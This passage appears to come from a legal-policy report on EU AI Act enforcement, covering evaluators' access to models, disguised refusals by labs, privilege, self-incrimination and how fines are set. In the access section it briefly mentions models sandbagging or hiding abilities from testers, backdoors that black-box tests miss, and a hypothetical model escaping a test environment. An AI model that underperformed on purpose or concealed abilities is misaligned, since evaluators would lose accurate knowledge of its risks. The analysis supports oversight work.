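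| Internal access | Use versions and tools that customers never see |
| Source code | Read the software that trains, runs or filters the model |
| Weights | Examine the model's internal numbers or retrain it |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version and safeguards are really running |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state | Look inside the model during a task and change what they find |

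The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission can demand any level of access that the lab's employees have, as long as it suits the evaluation's objectives. An API may be enough to test whether customers can get help with a cyberattack, but testers who suspect that the model is hiding an ability need more access.

The provider must give access "without undue delay", even if the deadline is weeks away. It must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Its terms of service could be such a constraint. If they forbid customers from trying to bypass safeguards, the provider should exempt the testers in writing.

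### What each level of access reveals

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access, which means seeing just the model's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. The regulator can see more only if the company cooperates.

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with black-box access can find a model's dangerous abilities and ways around its safeguards. If they can also read the model's written reasoning, they can better judge whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. But they can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

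Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who try 1,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

Grey-box access lets testers see some of the model's internals. These can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. Testers can use them to estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. They may also be able to train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that its safety training suppressed.

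White-box access lets testers read and change a model's internal activity, which sometimes uncovers dangerous behaviour that no prompt revealed. This matters most if a model might underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives the example of OpenAI's o3. The evaluation organisation METR warned that its tests of that model were "not robust to sandbagging".

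Testers also need time. The code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations done for signatories. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week. With three weeks or less, testers can find obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The labels can cause misunderstandings. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals, while *AI Forensics* uses it for access to records such as usage logs and system prompts, but not to the internals. If the Commission demanded only "grey-box access", a lab could supply the logs and claim to have complied. The Commission should therefore list exactly what it wants.

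Even with good testers and deep access to a model, the Office will still depend on companies to answer truthfully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for private audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

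### Refusals, disguised refusals and defensible limits

A lab can block an evaluation without ever saying no. In a disguised refusal, it appears to give access but does so in a form that prevents the testers from doing their work. A defensible limit restricts the testers but still lets them complete the evaluation. These categories are not in the AI Act, so the classifications below are predictions:

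| What the lab does | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no access by the deadline and gets no extension | Clear refusal | The decision sets the deadline |
| Gives access a day late because of an unforeseeable server failure | Defensible limit | The lab was probably not negligent |
| Limits requests so tightly that the tests cannot finish | Disguised refusal | The testers cannot complete the evaluation |
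| Supplies a different version without saying so | Disguised refusal | The results describe the wrong model |
| Leaves refusal filters on after the Commission asked for them to be off | Disguised refusal | The tests measure the filters instead of the model's abilities |
| Lets testers use the weights only on its premises | Defensible limit, if the decision permits it and the tests can run there | The testers can do the same work |

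Rate limits are the easiest of these to assess, because their effect can be calculated. Suppose the testers have 200 cyberattack tasks, want 50 attempts at each and need 100 requests to the model per attempt, for a total of a million requests. This takes about 69 days at 10 requests a minute and about 7 days at 100 a minute. If the testers have four weeks, they can't finish the evaluation at the lower limit. The lab may have good reasons for applying that limit to every customer, but this is a weak defence once the testers have explained the problem.

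Labs update their models often, so version changes can disrupt an evaluation even when the lab is honest. The lab should keep the version named in the decision available and unchanged until the evaluation ends, so that evaluators can repeat their tests. If it no longer runs that version, it should say so immediately and offer the closest one. If it secretly substitutes a safer version, it may commit a second procedural infringement by supplying misleading information.

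Testers should leave the filters on to measure the risk to the public, and turn them off to measure what the model could do if somebody got around them. Uuk asked the Commission to state that its powers cover the model both with and without filters, but the final regulation does not mention this. If the lab's own employees use a version without safeguards, the Commission can demand it as employee-level access. If no such version exists, the lab can reasonably argue that Article 92 covers access to a model and does not oblige anyone to build a new one. That argument would not excuse leaving on a separate filter that an engineer could switch off in a minute. The lab should also stop its abuse-detection software from suspending the testers' accounts when they ask for help with an attack.

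The regulation refers to "access to model weights", not to a copy of them. A secure room at the lab would therefore satisfy an ordinary request if it had enough computing power and the testers could work there for as long as they needed. Offering only two hours a week on one slow machine would amount to a refusal. If the Commission's decision expressly demands a copy, a lab that offers only the room has refused, even if it has good reasons. A lab that prefers to offer a room should propose it before the Commission adopts the decision.

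Article 92 obliges the provider to give "the access requested", so the Commission has a good answer to a lab accused of a disguised refusal that might argue it did give access, though poor access. The implementing regulation's ban on material constraints cannot create a new fine, but it helps explain what that duty means. The Commission can also rely on the ground in Article 101 that covers infringing the Act's provisions. Its case would be strongest if the decision set a minimum speed and the lab missed it. If the decision set none, the two sides would have to argue over whether the constraint was material.

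### Choosing the outside experts

The Commission can appoint experts to test the model on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call for applicants, directly from the Scientific Panel, or under the EU's procurement rules. It may keep a standing list of applicants and appoint experts from that list without a new selection.

Experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work carefully and objectively. The Commission assesses independence by considering shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

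A provider can submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert does not meet these criteria. The example lab would have a strong objection to someone who was advising a rival eight months ago, but a weak one to a professor who once criticised its safety tests in a journal. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, but it does not have to. The clause refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation, although its meaning is clear enough.

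The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to tell the lab who the experts are, and it does not pause the lab's deadline for giving access while the Commission considers an objection to them. A lab that withheld access until it got a reply would risk a fine for refusing, so it should object immediately and keep preparing to give access.

The Office has also worked on a system for scoring the outside evaluators that providers use for their own tests under Article 55. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an October 2026 report page, describes independence as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. These scores do not determine who can carry out an evaluation under Article 92, but a provider could cite the same criteria in an objection.

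### The dispute over security

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab cannot take the weights back. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, cites a RAND study that catalogued 38 ways to attack weights. It argues that regulators who require labs to guard their weights closely should not then demand access to them. It also fears that governments with weaker security or hostile aims would make the same demand. BSA says the Office can learn everything it needs through a controlled API, joint testing or a secure environment that leaves the weights in the lab's custody.

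BSA is right that copying weights is dangerous, but an ordinary API does not always give testers what they need. Testers need to run experiments on the weights, which rarely requires taking them out of the lab. Even Charnock and colleagues, who favour deeper access, say that a lab can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through a special API while the weights stay on its own servers, or let testers work on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

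Secure enclaves, protected hardware that lets users work on data they cannot copy, could eventually help more. But Charnock and colleagues note that such tools need to become more efficient before labs can rely on them for large computations.

Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, and both they and the Commission must have adequate cybersecurity. Article 78 of the Act also allows the Commission to request only data that is strictly necessary. These duties should discourage careless or dishonest experts, but they do not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into an expert's computer. This is a good reason to keep the weights at the lab whenever the tests can run there.

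The argument over logs is harder to settle. A lab that can see the testers' prompts can learn what they are looking for and adjust the model before they finish, so Uuk supported the Commission's power to have logging switched off. CCIA Europe replied that logs help a lab protect its model against intruders, as Article 55 requires. BSA added that without logs, a lab cannot check whether testers used their access only for the evaluation.

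Both concerns are legitimate, but a lab can guard against theft without reading prompts. The million requests in the earlier example might return 5 gigabytes of text. If the model's weights take up 1 terabyte, the lab could cap the total data leaving the test environment at 10 gigabytes, which is twice what the testers need but only 1% of the weights. The regulation lets the Commission have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation, and the lab could argue that this power does not cover a cap that records nothing about the tests.

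If US export controls prohibited the example lab from sending its weights to Europe, the lab could not lawfully comply with a Commission request for a copy. Testing in California might not solve the problem, because US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. The lab should identify the exact restriction, because a general reference to "export controls" would look like an excuse. It should also apply for a licence if one is available and offer whatever access remains lawful.

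BSA also raised the problem of servers that belong to someone else. Many providers run their models on a cloud company's computers, and an open-weight model may run on thousands of machines its developer does not know about. A provider cannot let evaluators into a data centre it does not control, but it can still give them access to the model and ask the cloud company for permission. It would be unwise for a provider to claim that access was impossible without having asked.

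### What changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted on the draft rules from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) welcomed the draft as a well-structured framework. The software and technology associations wanted narrower access, while Uuk wanted deeper access and stricter rules for experts.

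| Subject | What respondents wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | BSA wanted to delete it, and Uuk supported it | Kept |
| Changing the system state | BSA wanted testers only to inspect it | Kept, but only during interaction with the model |
| Logs | BSA and CCIA Europe wanted to delete the power, and Uuk supported it | Kept, but the Commission can no longer have logging tools removed |
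| Objections to experts | CCIA Europe wanted a formal right to object | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | Uuk wanted declarations, a power to dismiss and a 12-month ban on joining a provider afterwards | Declarations and a power to dismiss, but no ban |
| Experts' security | CCIA Europe wanted strict, verified requirements | The Commission must assess it before appointing an expert |
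| Dialogue before access | BSA wanted to make it compulsory | Still optional |
| Length of evaluations | Uuk wanted it to reflect the model's risk and complexity | No minimum |

The Commission therefore kept almost all its powers and added procedural protections. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that the business association AI & Partners proposed limiting access to what is "necessary and proportionate". The final text requires only that access be "appropriate" to the evaluation's objectives, a test the Commission can meet more easily. A lab that wants a stricter test must rely on the Act itself, such as the "strictly necessary" limit in Article 78.

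CCIA Europe also objected to appointing members of the Scientific Panel as evaluators, because the panel's job is to warn the Office about dangerous models. The objection was unlikely to succeed, since Article 92 expressly allows such appointments, but the concern about impartiality was reasonable. An expert who voted to issue an alert about a model may be reluctant to conclude that the model is safe, so the Commission would do better to choose someone else to test it.

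The final text also appears to have added the power to set minimum speeds and the ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation. These are probably the most important changes for a lab inclined to offer slow or restricted access.

### Evaluators who work inside a lab

The Office is now considering a more continuous form of testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a lab's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office wants advice on how long evaluators should stay, how to settle disputes over what they may examine and when a lab may redact their reports. Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena's *How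 the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could see things that a short test misses, such as an internal model that the lab never releases. Martino Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because a lab's safety also depends on choices such as what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without dictating them. An evaluator who attends the lab's meetings would have a better chance of learning why it stopped testing than one who only has access to the model.

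If the example lab voluntarily gave such evaluators access and later ended it, the lab would not have denied access under Article 101, because the Commission had not requested it. The Office could still ask under Article 91 why the lab ended the arrangement, or demand access for its own testers under Article 92. The lab could then be fined for refusing either request.

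## When a company may lawfully refuse

A model provider can sometimes leave a question unanswered without committing a procedural infringement. The main grounds for this come from judgments on EU competition law. Article 91 does not list them, and the implementing regulation mentions neither self-incrimination nor legal privilege.

No court has yet applied those judgments to the AI Act, but most of them should apply to it because they protect a company's rights of defence. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010) that these rights are fundamental in all proceedings that can lead to a fine.

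### Self-incrimination

A company under investigation has no general right to silence, but the Commission cannot force it to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled on a questionnaire that the Commission had sent to Orkem, a company it suspected of fixing prices. According to the case summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, Orkem had to describe its meetings with other producers and hand over its documents, even if they incriminated it. It did not have to give details of "every step or concerted measure" taken to support prices, because that would have meant confessing to the cartel.

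The Court of Justice of the European Union (1989) gave the same reasons in the parallel Solvay case. Answers to early questions may decide the whole case, so a company that had to confess then would have little left to defend later.

In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance applied the rule to each question separately. The Commission had asked a German steel tube maker about meetings between European and Japanese producers. The company had to supply the dates, places, participants, travel records and any minutes. It did not have to describe the purpose of the meetings or what the producers decided there, because the Commission clearly suspected them of agreeing on prices. It also did not have to explain how those decisions related to four older agreements.

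The Commission wanted the description only if the company could not find the documents. This right is therefore less useful to a company that kept good minutes than to one that kept no written records.

In *SGL Carbon* (2006), the Court of Justice repeated that companies must produce incriminating documents but need not admit an infringement. The rule has changed little since. Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley (2025) call this protection a "very limited right" in *Cartels 2025*, a guide for practitioners.

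Individuals have more protection. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found in *Funke* (1993) that France had violated a man's right to silence by convicting him for not producing bank statements. In *Saunders* (1996), it objected to prosecutors using answers that a suspect had been legally compelled to give to fraud inspectors. The right covered ordinary factual answers as well as confessions, but not material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with *Funke*.

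The EU's Court of Justice followed the Strasbourg approach for individuals in *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021). Italy's financial regulator had fined a man, "DB", €300,000 for insider dealing and €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. The court held that a regulator cannot punish an individual for withholding answers that might expose him to a criminal penalty, or to an administrative fine severe enough to count as criminal. He still had to attend the hearing and could not use the right as a delaying tactic. The court expressly kept the narrower *Orkem* rule for companies.

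The example lab is a company, so it has only the narrower right. An individual who releases a model on their own could also be a provider, and could probably refuse to answer even factual questions, because a fine of up to €15 million looks criminal in nature. An engineer at the lab might also have a personal right to silence if officials questioned her during an inspection and national prosecutors could use her answers against her. Even if she stayed silent, the lab would have to supply the facts it knew from other sources.

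### Five questions to the example lab

Suppose that the Commission suspects the lab of releasing its model without adequate testing. On the competition judgments, the lab's position would be roughly this:

| Question | Must the lab answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Send the records of all cyberattack tests before release." | Yes | The documents already exist |
| "Who attended the release meeting on 3 May, and what papers did they receive?" | Yes | The question asks only for facts and existing papers |
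| "Did you test the version you released?" | Probably | The question is factual, although a "no" may come close to an admission |
| "What did managers agree on 3 May about leaving out the bad trials?" | No, but it must send any minutes | An answer might admit an agreement to hide evidence |
| "Why did your testing fall short of Article 55?" | No | The question assumes an infringement |

Under the AI Act, admitting a fact is often almost the same as admitting an infringement, because the Act requires providers to carry out particular tasks such as testing and record-keeping. A provider that says it did not test its model has nearly admitted to breaking the Act. In a cartel case, by contrast, a company can admit attending a meeting without admitting that it fixed prices there.

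A court would probably still require an answer. If labs could refuse to say whether they had done what the Act requires, the Commission could hardly supervise them. The lab could also still argue in its defence that its tests on an earlier version were enough.

Whether a company may refuse to answer the last two questions depends on the context. The steel tube maker could decline partly because the Commission already suspected it of wrongdoing. If the Office sent thirty companies a neutral question about how they decide that a model is ready for release, they could answer without admitting wrongdoing, so none could safely refuse.

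A company that may lawfully decline to answer a question still may not give a misleading answer. The lab could lawfully decline to answer the fourth question, but saying that managers "discussed the launch schedule" would be misleading.

### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers from the regulator. Under the Court of Justice's judgment in *AM&S* (1982), the communication must relate to the client's rights of defence, and the lawyer must be independent, meaning not employed by the client. The lawyer must also be qualified in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

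*Akzo Nobel* concerned the second condition. During an inspection near Manchester in 2003, Commission officials copied two emails between a manager and the group's in-house competition lawyer. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, and his contract guaranteed his professional independence. The court still refused to protect the emails. It reasoned that an in-house lawyer depends on his employer for his income and cannot ignore its commercial strategy, whatever his contract or professional rules require. It also found no clear trend among the member states towards protecting in-house advice.

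Mason Hayes & Curran's *New commentary on EU legal professional privilege* notes that nobody has confirmed how these rules apply under the AI Act. The firm advises companies to assume that communications with in-house lawyers may not be privileged. National authorities may apply different rules. Ireland, for example, is one of five member states that can protect in-house advice, so the example lab might have to give the Commission an email that it could withhold from an Irish authority.

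The consequences are serious for internal incident reviews. Suppose a model escapes from the lab's test environment, and the lab's head of legal asks the engineers what went wrong. They write a frank memo saying the team ignored two warnings. The Commission can probably demand that memo, even if every page is marked "privileged".

If the lab instead asks an outside lawyer in Brussels how to defend itself against a likely fine, it can probably withhold both the question and the advice. It cannot withhold the server logs or the two warnings by sending copies to the lawyer. Advice from an outside firm in San Francisco may not be protected unless the lawyer who gives it has the right European qualification. If the lawyer's report is really an engineering review meant to prevent another escape, the lab may fail the first condition.

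That first condition may be loosening. Van Bael & Bellis (2025), another law firm, criticises the Commission for limiting privilege to investigations and excluding legal advice. It cites *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*, a 2022 judgment in which the Court of Justice based the protection of lawyers' confidentiality on the right to privacy. On that view, the lab could also protect advice it sought from outside lawyers before any investigation began. The argument gives weaker support for protecting advice from in-house lawyers.

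Critics say the present rule discourages companies from assessing their own risks candidly, as Hogan Lovells reports from a consultation on the competition rules. This objection is stronger for AI than for cartels, because a lab needs its engineers to write down exactly how a model escaped, and they may hesitate if the Commission can read what they write.

But extending legal privilege to in-house lawyers would create a bigger problem, because a lab could copy them into every discussion of safety testing, and the Commission would lose much of the evidence that only the lab has. Smaller fines for labs that find and fix their own mistakes would be a better way to encourage frank reviews.

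The EU is unlikely to extend legal privilege to in-house lawyers soon. In a policy brief of 10 November 2025, officials in the Commission's competition department found no compelling reason to do so, according to HSF Kramer's *No change for in house lawyers EU legal privilege status* (2025). The brief is not the Commission's official position, although Freshfields' *Between Akzo and the Charter* gives it significant weight. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission is revising its competition procedure and expects a draft in the first half of 2027. Even if the new rules protected in-house lawyers, they would not automatically apply to the AI Act.

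A lab that withholds a document as privileged should give the Commission the document's date, author and recipient, and the reason for withholding it, so that the Commission can test the claim.

### Requests that are too vague or too broad

The Commission can demand only information that it needs for a stated purpose. If the purpose is too vague, neither the company nor a court can judge whether the information is necessary. The Court of Justice annulled a request for this reason in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016).

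The Commission had sent the German cement maker a 94-page questionnaire in 2011 about transactions in twelve countries over ten years. It explained the investigation in two short paragraphs, which mentioned import restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products. The court found this too vague to show which products the Commission was investigating or what it suspected. The court was particularly critical because the Commission had begun its inspections more than two years earlier and already knew enough to be more precise.

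A lab could use the same argument against a letter demanding three years of messages "to assess compliance with the AI Act". The argument would be much weaker against a letter whose stated purpose was to check whether the lab had tested a named model for cyberattack risks before release. The Commission can also expect courts to be more tolerant of the first letter in an inquiry than of later ones. By November 2026 it had documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, so a court might expect its follow-up questions to have a more specific purpose than its questions in August.

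The Commission has more freedom under Article 91 of the AI Act than in competition cases, where it has to identify a suspected infringement. Article 91 also allows it to check compliance without suspecting anyone, so for a routine request it may be enough to name the duty it is checking.

A request can have a precise purpose and still be broad, as happened when the Commission investigated Meta's use of data and its Marketplace service. According to Alessi's *T-451/20* (2026), the Commission first asked for categories of internal documents and received only a handful. It then ordered Meta to search its files for particular terms. After months of negotiation, the Commission reduced the number of people whose files Meta had to search from 58 to 3, but the terms remained broad. They included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and the Commission threatened a penalty of €8 million a day,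 according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023).

Meta argued that the search would produce many irrelevant and private documents, but the General Court dismissed its action in May 2023. The Commission needed only to reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it establish the suspected infringement. It did not have to justify each search term separately, and the court reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged. If one of those had been too vague, the court would have struck it out and left the rest of the request in force.

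At an AI lab, "attack" and "exploit" appear in thousands of harmless messages, but that alone would probably not justify refusing to search for them. The example lab would have a stronger case if it ran the search, read a random sample of 500 results and reported that only 10 concerned the cyberattack tests. It could then propose a narrower search, such as "attack" in messages sent by the testing team. The Commission might refuse, but the lab would have evidence to show a court.

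A company also may not lawfully refuse a request just because the Commission already has the evidence it needs. In the Solvay case, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to keep asking questions even when it had proof of an infringement, so that it could establish how long the infringement lasted and who else took part.

Sensitive personal information needs more care. In the Meta case, the Commission agreed to use a virtual data room, a secure online space, for documents that were unrelated to the business and contained sensitive personal details. The General Court found that the data room and officials' duty of professional secrecy together gave enough protection. It did not require a data room for business documents that contained such details. A lab could ask for a data room if a search turned up an employee's medical messages, or if its usage logs contained users' conversations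 about their health, but it could not withhold a safety discussion merely because a participant mentioned being ill.

### Trade secrets, contracts and foreign law

These three objections usually affect how a lab hands over information, not whether it has to. An EU competition ruling summarised by the legal database Lexploria held that a company cannot cite business secrecy to resist a decision ordering it to give the Commission a document. A secret keeps its value if only officials who must protect it can read it. The main risk is disclosure to competitors, which the law deals with separately.

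In a fining case, the European Commission can require the lab to mark its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the lab does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission disputes a claim, it must warn the lab and give it a week to object. It can then order disclosure by a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. The lab should therefore mark its training methods as secret when it first sends them, and keep its claims narrow enough to defend.

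Model weights are a special case because a thief could use them directly, so labs and the Commission disagree about where testers should work.

A contract is a weaker reason to withhold information than a trade secret. Suppose the example lab has promised an outside testing company not to disclose the company's report. If that promise overrode the AI Act, any lab could avoid supervision by signing confidentiality agreements with its contractors. The lab should warn the testing company, ask the Commission to treat the report as confidential and send it by the deadline.

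A lab might break foreign law, such as California's, by obeying the Commission. But the EU courts give national rules little weight when defining a company's duties to the Commission. A steel tube maker argued that German law gave it a full right to silence, and the Court of First Instance held that German law made no difference. An EU court is unlikely to be more generous to a lab that cites American law.

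If a US court order prohibits disclosure, the lab should send the Commission the order, apply to the US court for permission and supply everything the order does not cover. No court has decided whether such an order would excuse a model provider, but these steps would at least help the lab argue for a smaller fine.

### Challenging a request without committing the offence

A lab with a good objection can still be fined if it raises the objection badly. The steel tube maker raised its objections well. Its lawyers answered the questions they accepted and declined in writing to answer the other four. When the Commission insisted, they refused again, and the company went to court only after the Commission issued a formal decision. It won on the most intrusive questions, lost on the rest and recovered two thirds of its legal costs.

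The example lab could write something similar before its deadline:

> We enclose full answers to questions 1 to 9. Question 10 asks why our testing fell short of Article 55. We decline to answer it because doing so might require us to admit an infringement that the Commission must prove, but we enclose the minutes of the meetings it mentions. We have also withheld a letter of 4 May from our outside lawyer in Brussels about our defence, because it is legally privileged.

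The Commission then knows what is missing and why. It can withdraw the question, rephrase it or insist on an answer. The lab does not need a court's permission to rely on a right it has, but it bears the risk of being wrong about that right.

If the Commission insists, the lab can bring an action for annulment, which asks the General Court to cancel the request. Under general EU law, the lab has two months and ten days from the day it receives a decision to bring the action. It should challenge each disputed question separately, because the court can annul some and uphold the others.

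Filing an action does not suspend the deadline for answering. If the lab received a decision on 1 March with three weeks to reply, it would have to answer by 22 March, although it could file its action as late as 11 May. The judgment would take much longer. After filing, the steel tube maker waited about two and a half years for a judgment, Meta almost three and HeidelbergCement, which had to appeal, nearly five.

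The lab can therefore apply for interim relief, a temporary order from the court's president. It must show that it has a serious case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment without the order. The president also weighs the lab's interests against the Commission's. Fear of a fine or of handing over embarrassing documents will rarely be enough. Exposure of private medical details is a better argument, because it can't be undone once officials have read them.

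Meta's application shows what a company can realistically expect. In July 2020 the president suspended the original request while considering the application, and Meta meanwhile handed over almost a million documents. In October the president refused a longer suspension but ordered the Commission to use the data room for sensitive material, which gave Meta's employees better protection.

A lab that has already handed over a document can still have a reason to sue. In *Akzo Nobel*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an official breaches privilege by taking a privileged document, even if the Commission never uses it. The company could therefore continue its case for as long as the Commission kept copies.

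All these companies were challenging formal decisions, and a demand for access to a model is also a formal decision. It is less clear whether a company can challenge a request for information in court. EU competition law requires the Commission to tell a company that it can challenge a binding request in court, but the European Commission's text of Article 91 contains no such requirement. The unresolved question about letters titled "simple request" adds to the doubt.

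The better view is that a company can challenge such a letter immediately, because the threat of a fine for disobeying it gives it binding effects. The Commission could argue that the letter is merely a preparatory step, which the company can challenge only when it appeals against a fine.

Waiting is risky while the question is open. A company that could clearly have challenged a decision in time usually cannot dispute its validity later, so a lab that saved its objections for the fining case might lose them. If the stakes are high, it should ask the Commission at once whether the letter is binding, and file an action within two months of receiving the letter even if the Commission has not replied.

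## How a fine is decided, calculated and challenged

Before the European Commission can fine a model provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it reply. The Commission's implementing regulation sets out the steps of such a case but no deadline for the decision. In merger cases, the Commission fined Facebook, which admitted its infringement, about five months after sending its preliminary findings. General Electric (GE) and Sigma-Aldrich contested their cases, and fining them took 21 months and almost four years, respectively. A model provider that contests its case should probably expect it to last years.

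### Opening a case

The Commission can open a case on any of the four grounds in Article 101. Opening one adds little to its powers, because it can already demand information and test the model. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must let that company comment before closing it.

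It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a lab for disobeying urgent interim measures that it orders before opening a case, such as keeping a model off the market. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure only if the Commission requested it under Article 93, but the power to order interim measures is in the implementing regulation. A lab could also argue that the Commission cannot use a procedural regulation to give itself the power to stop sales. The Commission could avoid both arguments by relying on Article 93, which already lets it ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

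### Replying to preliminary findings

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The example lab could therefore put its test logs in an annex, but not ten pages of legal argument.

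The provider must reply in an official EU language and translate any supporting document that is not in one. A Chinese lab whose engineers keep notes in Chinese would have to translate every note it relied on, possibly within three weeks. The provider must also prove in writing that the people sending the reply are authorised to act for it.

The regulation does not mention an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition cases. A lab can ask for a meeting, but it should put everything important in the written reply.

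### Seeing the evidence

A provider can ask to see the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. How much it sees depends on who is reading:

- The provider itself receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed.
- Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not show the provider what they read.

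Suppose the Commission accuses the example lab of slowing down its testers, relying on the testers' report and a complaint from a software company. The lab's engineers can best judge whether the report is right, but they may see only a redacted copy. An outside engineer can read all of it but may not know how the lab's servers work. The lab should choose its outside experts early and explain its systems to them before they open the file, because afterwards the experts must be careful not to reveal redacted material through their questions.

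Within one week of getting access, the advisers can ask the Commission to give the lab a less redacted version of a document or to admit another adviser. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when the lab cannot properly defend itself otherwise. An adviser who takes a job with the lab or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

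In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers. Its internal documents and its correspondence with national authorities and the Scientific Panel are also inaccessible, although it may disclose and use information from them to prove an infringement.

The regulation contains no rule that the 21 days start only when the lab gets access to the file. A lab should request the file on the day it receives the findings and, if access comes late, ask for more time before the deadline expires. The Commission must consider the lab's right to be heard when it sets or extends a deadline, so refusing more time would give the lab a good argument in court.

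### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts when it stops. Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct starts the five years again, including:

- a request for information;
- a request for access to the model;
- an invitation to a structured dialogue;
- the opening of a case.

The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Suppose the example lab sent a misleading answer on 1 October 2026. If the Commission took no further step, it could fine the lab until 1 October 2031. If it asked the lab about the answer on 1 June 2030, it would have until 1 June 2035. Another question in 2034 would start a new five-year period, but the ten-year limit would end that period on 1 October 2036.

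The five-year limitation period is more favourable to a lab that lies than to one that ignores a request. Ignoring a request is probably a continuing infringement, so the five years do not start until the lab answers or the Commission drops the request. If the Commission follows its merger cases, a false answer is a complete infringement on the day the lab sends it, so the five years start then and could run out before the Commission discovers the lie.

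The Commission can reopen a closed case if it closed the case because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if a measure proves ineffective, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But the regulation does not extend the limitation period for reopened cases. If the Commission closed a case in 2027 and learned in 2034 that the provider had lied, it could reopen the case but would probably be too late to fine the provider for the old conduct.

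Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. That period restarts with any step to enforce payment and pauses while the company has been given time to pay.

### Calculating the amount

Article 101 requires the European Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to set a fine that is appropriate and "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Commission must also take account of commitments under the code of practice and any binding commitments the provider made to reduce a systemic risk. Article 101 does not mention cooperation or promise a discount for admitting an infringement. A provider that corrected its own mistake could still argue that this made the infringement shorter and less grave.

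There is no formula for turning these factors into a sum. Earlier fines for obstruction in EU competition and merger law give a rough idea, but they can be converted in two ways. The Commission could take the same share of turnover, or it could take the same share of the maximum fine, which is three times as high under Article 101:

| Earlier fine | Share of turnover | Same share of the example lab's turnover | Same share of its maximum fine |
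|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 0.05% | €10 million | €30 million |
| EPH | 0.25% | €50 million | €150 million |
| Eurofield, before its discount | 0.3% | €60 million | €180 million |
| Facebook, both infringements | 0.44% | €88 million | €264 million |

The last column is probably the better guide, because legislators chose a higher ceiling for AI models and presumably wanted higher fines, but every figure is still well below €600 million. The Commission has said its earlier fines do not bind it, and it could treat hiding a dangerous ability as much more serious than hiding a bottle cap.

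The ceilings themselves are simple to calculate:

| Maximum | Example lab (€20 billion turnover) | Small lab (€50 million turnover) |
|---|---|---|
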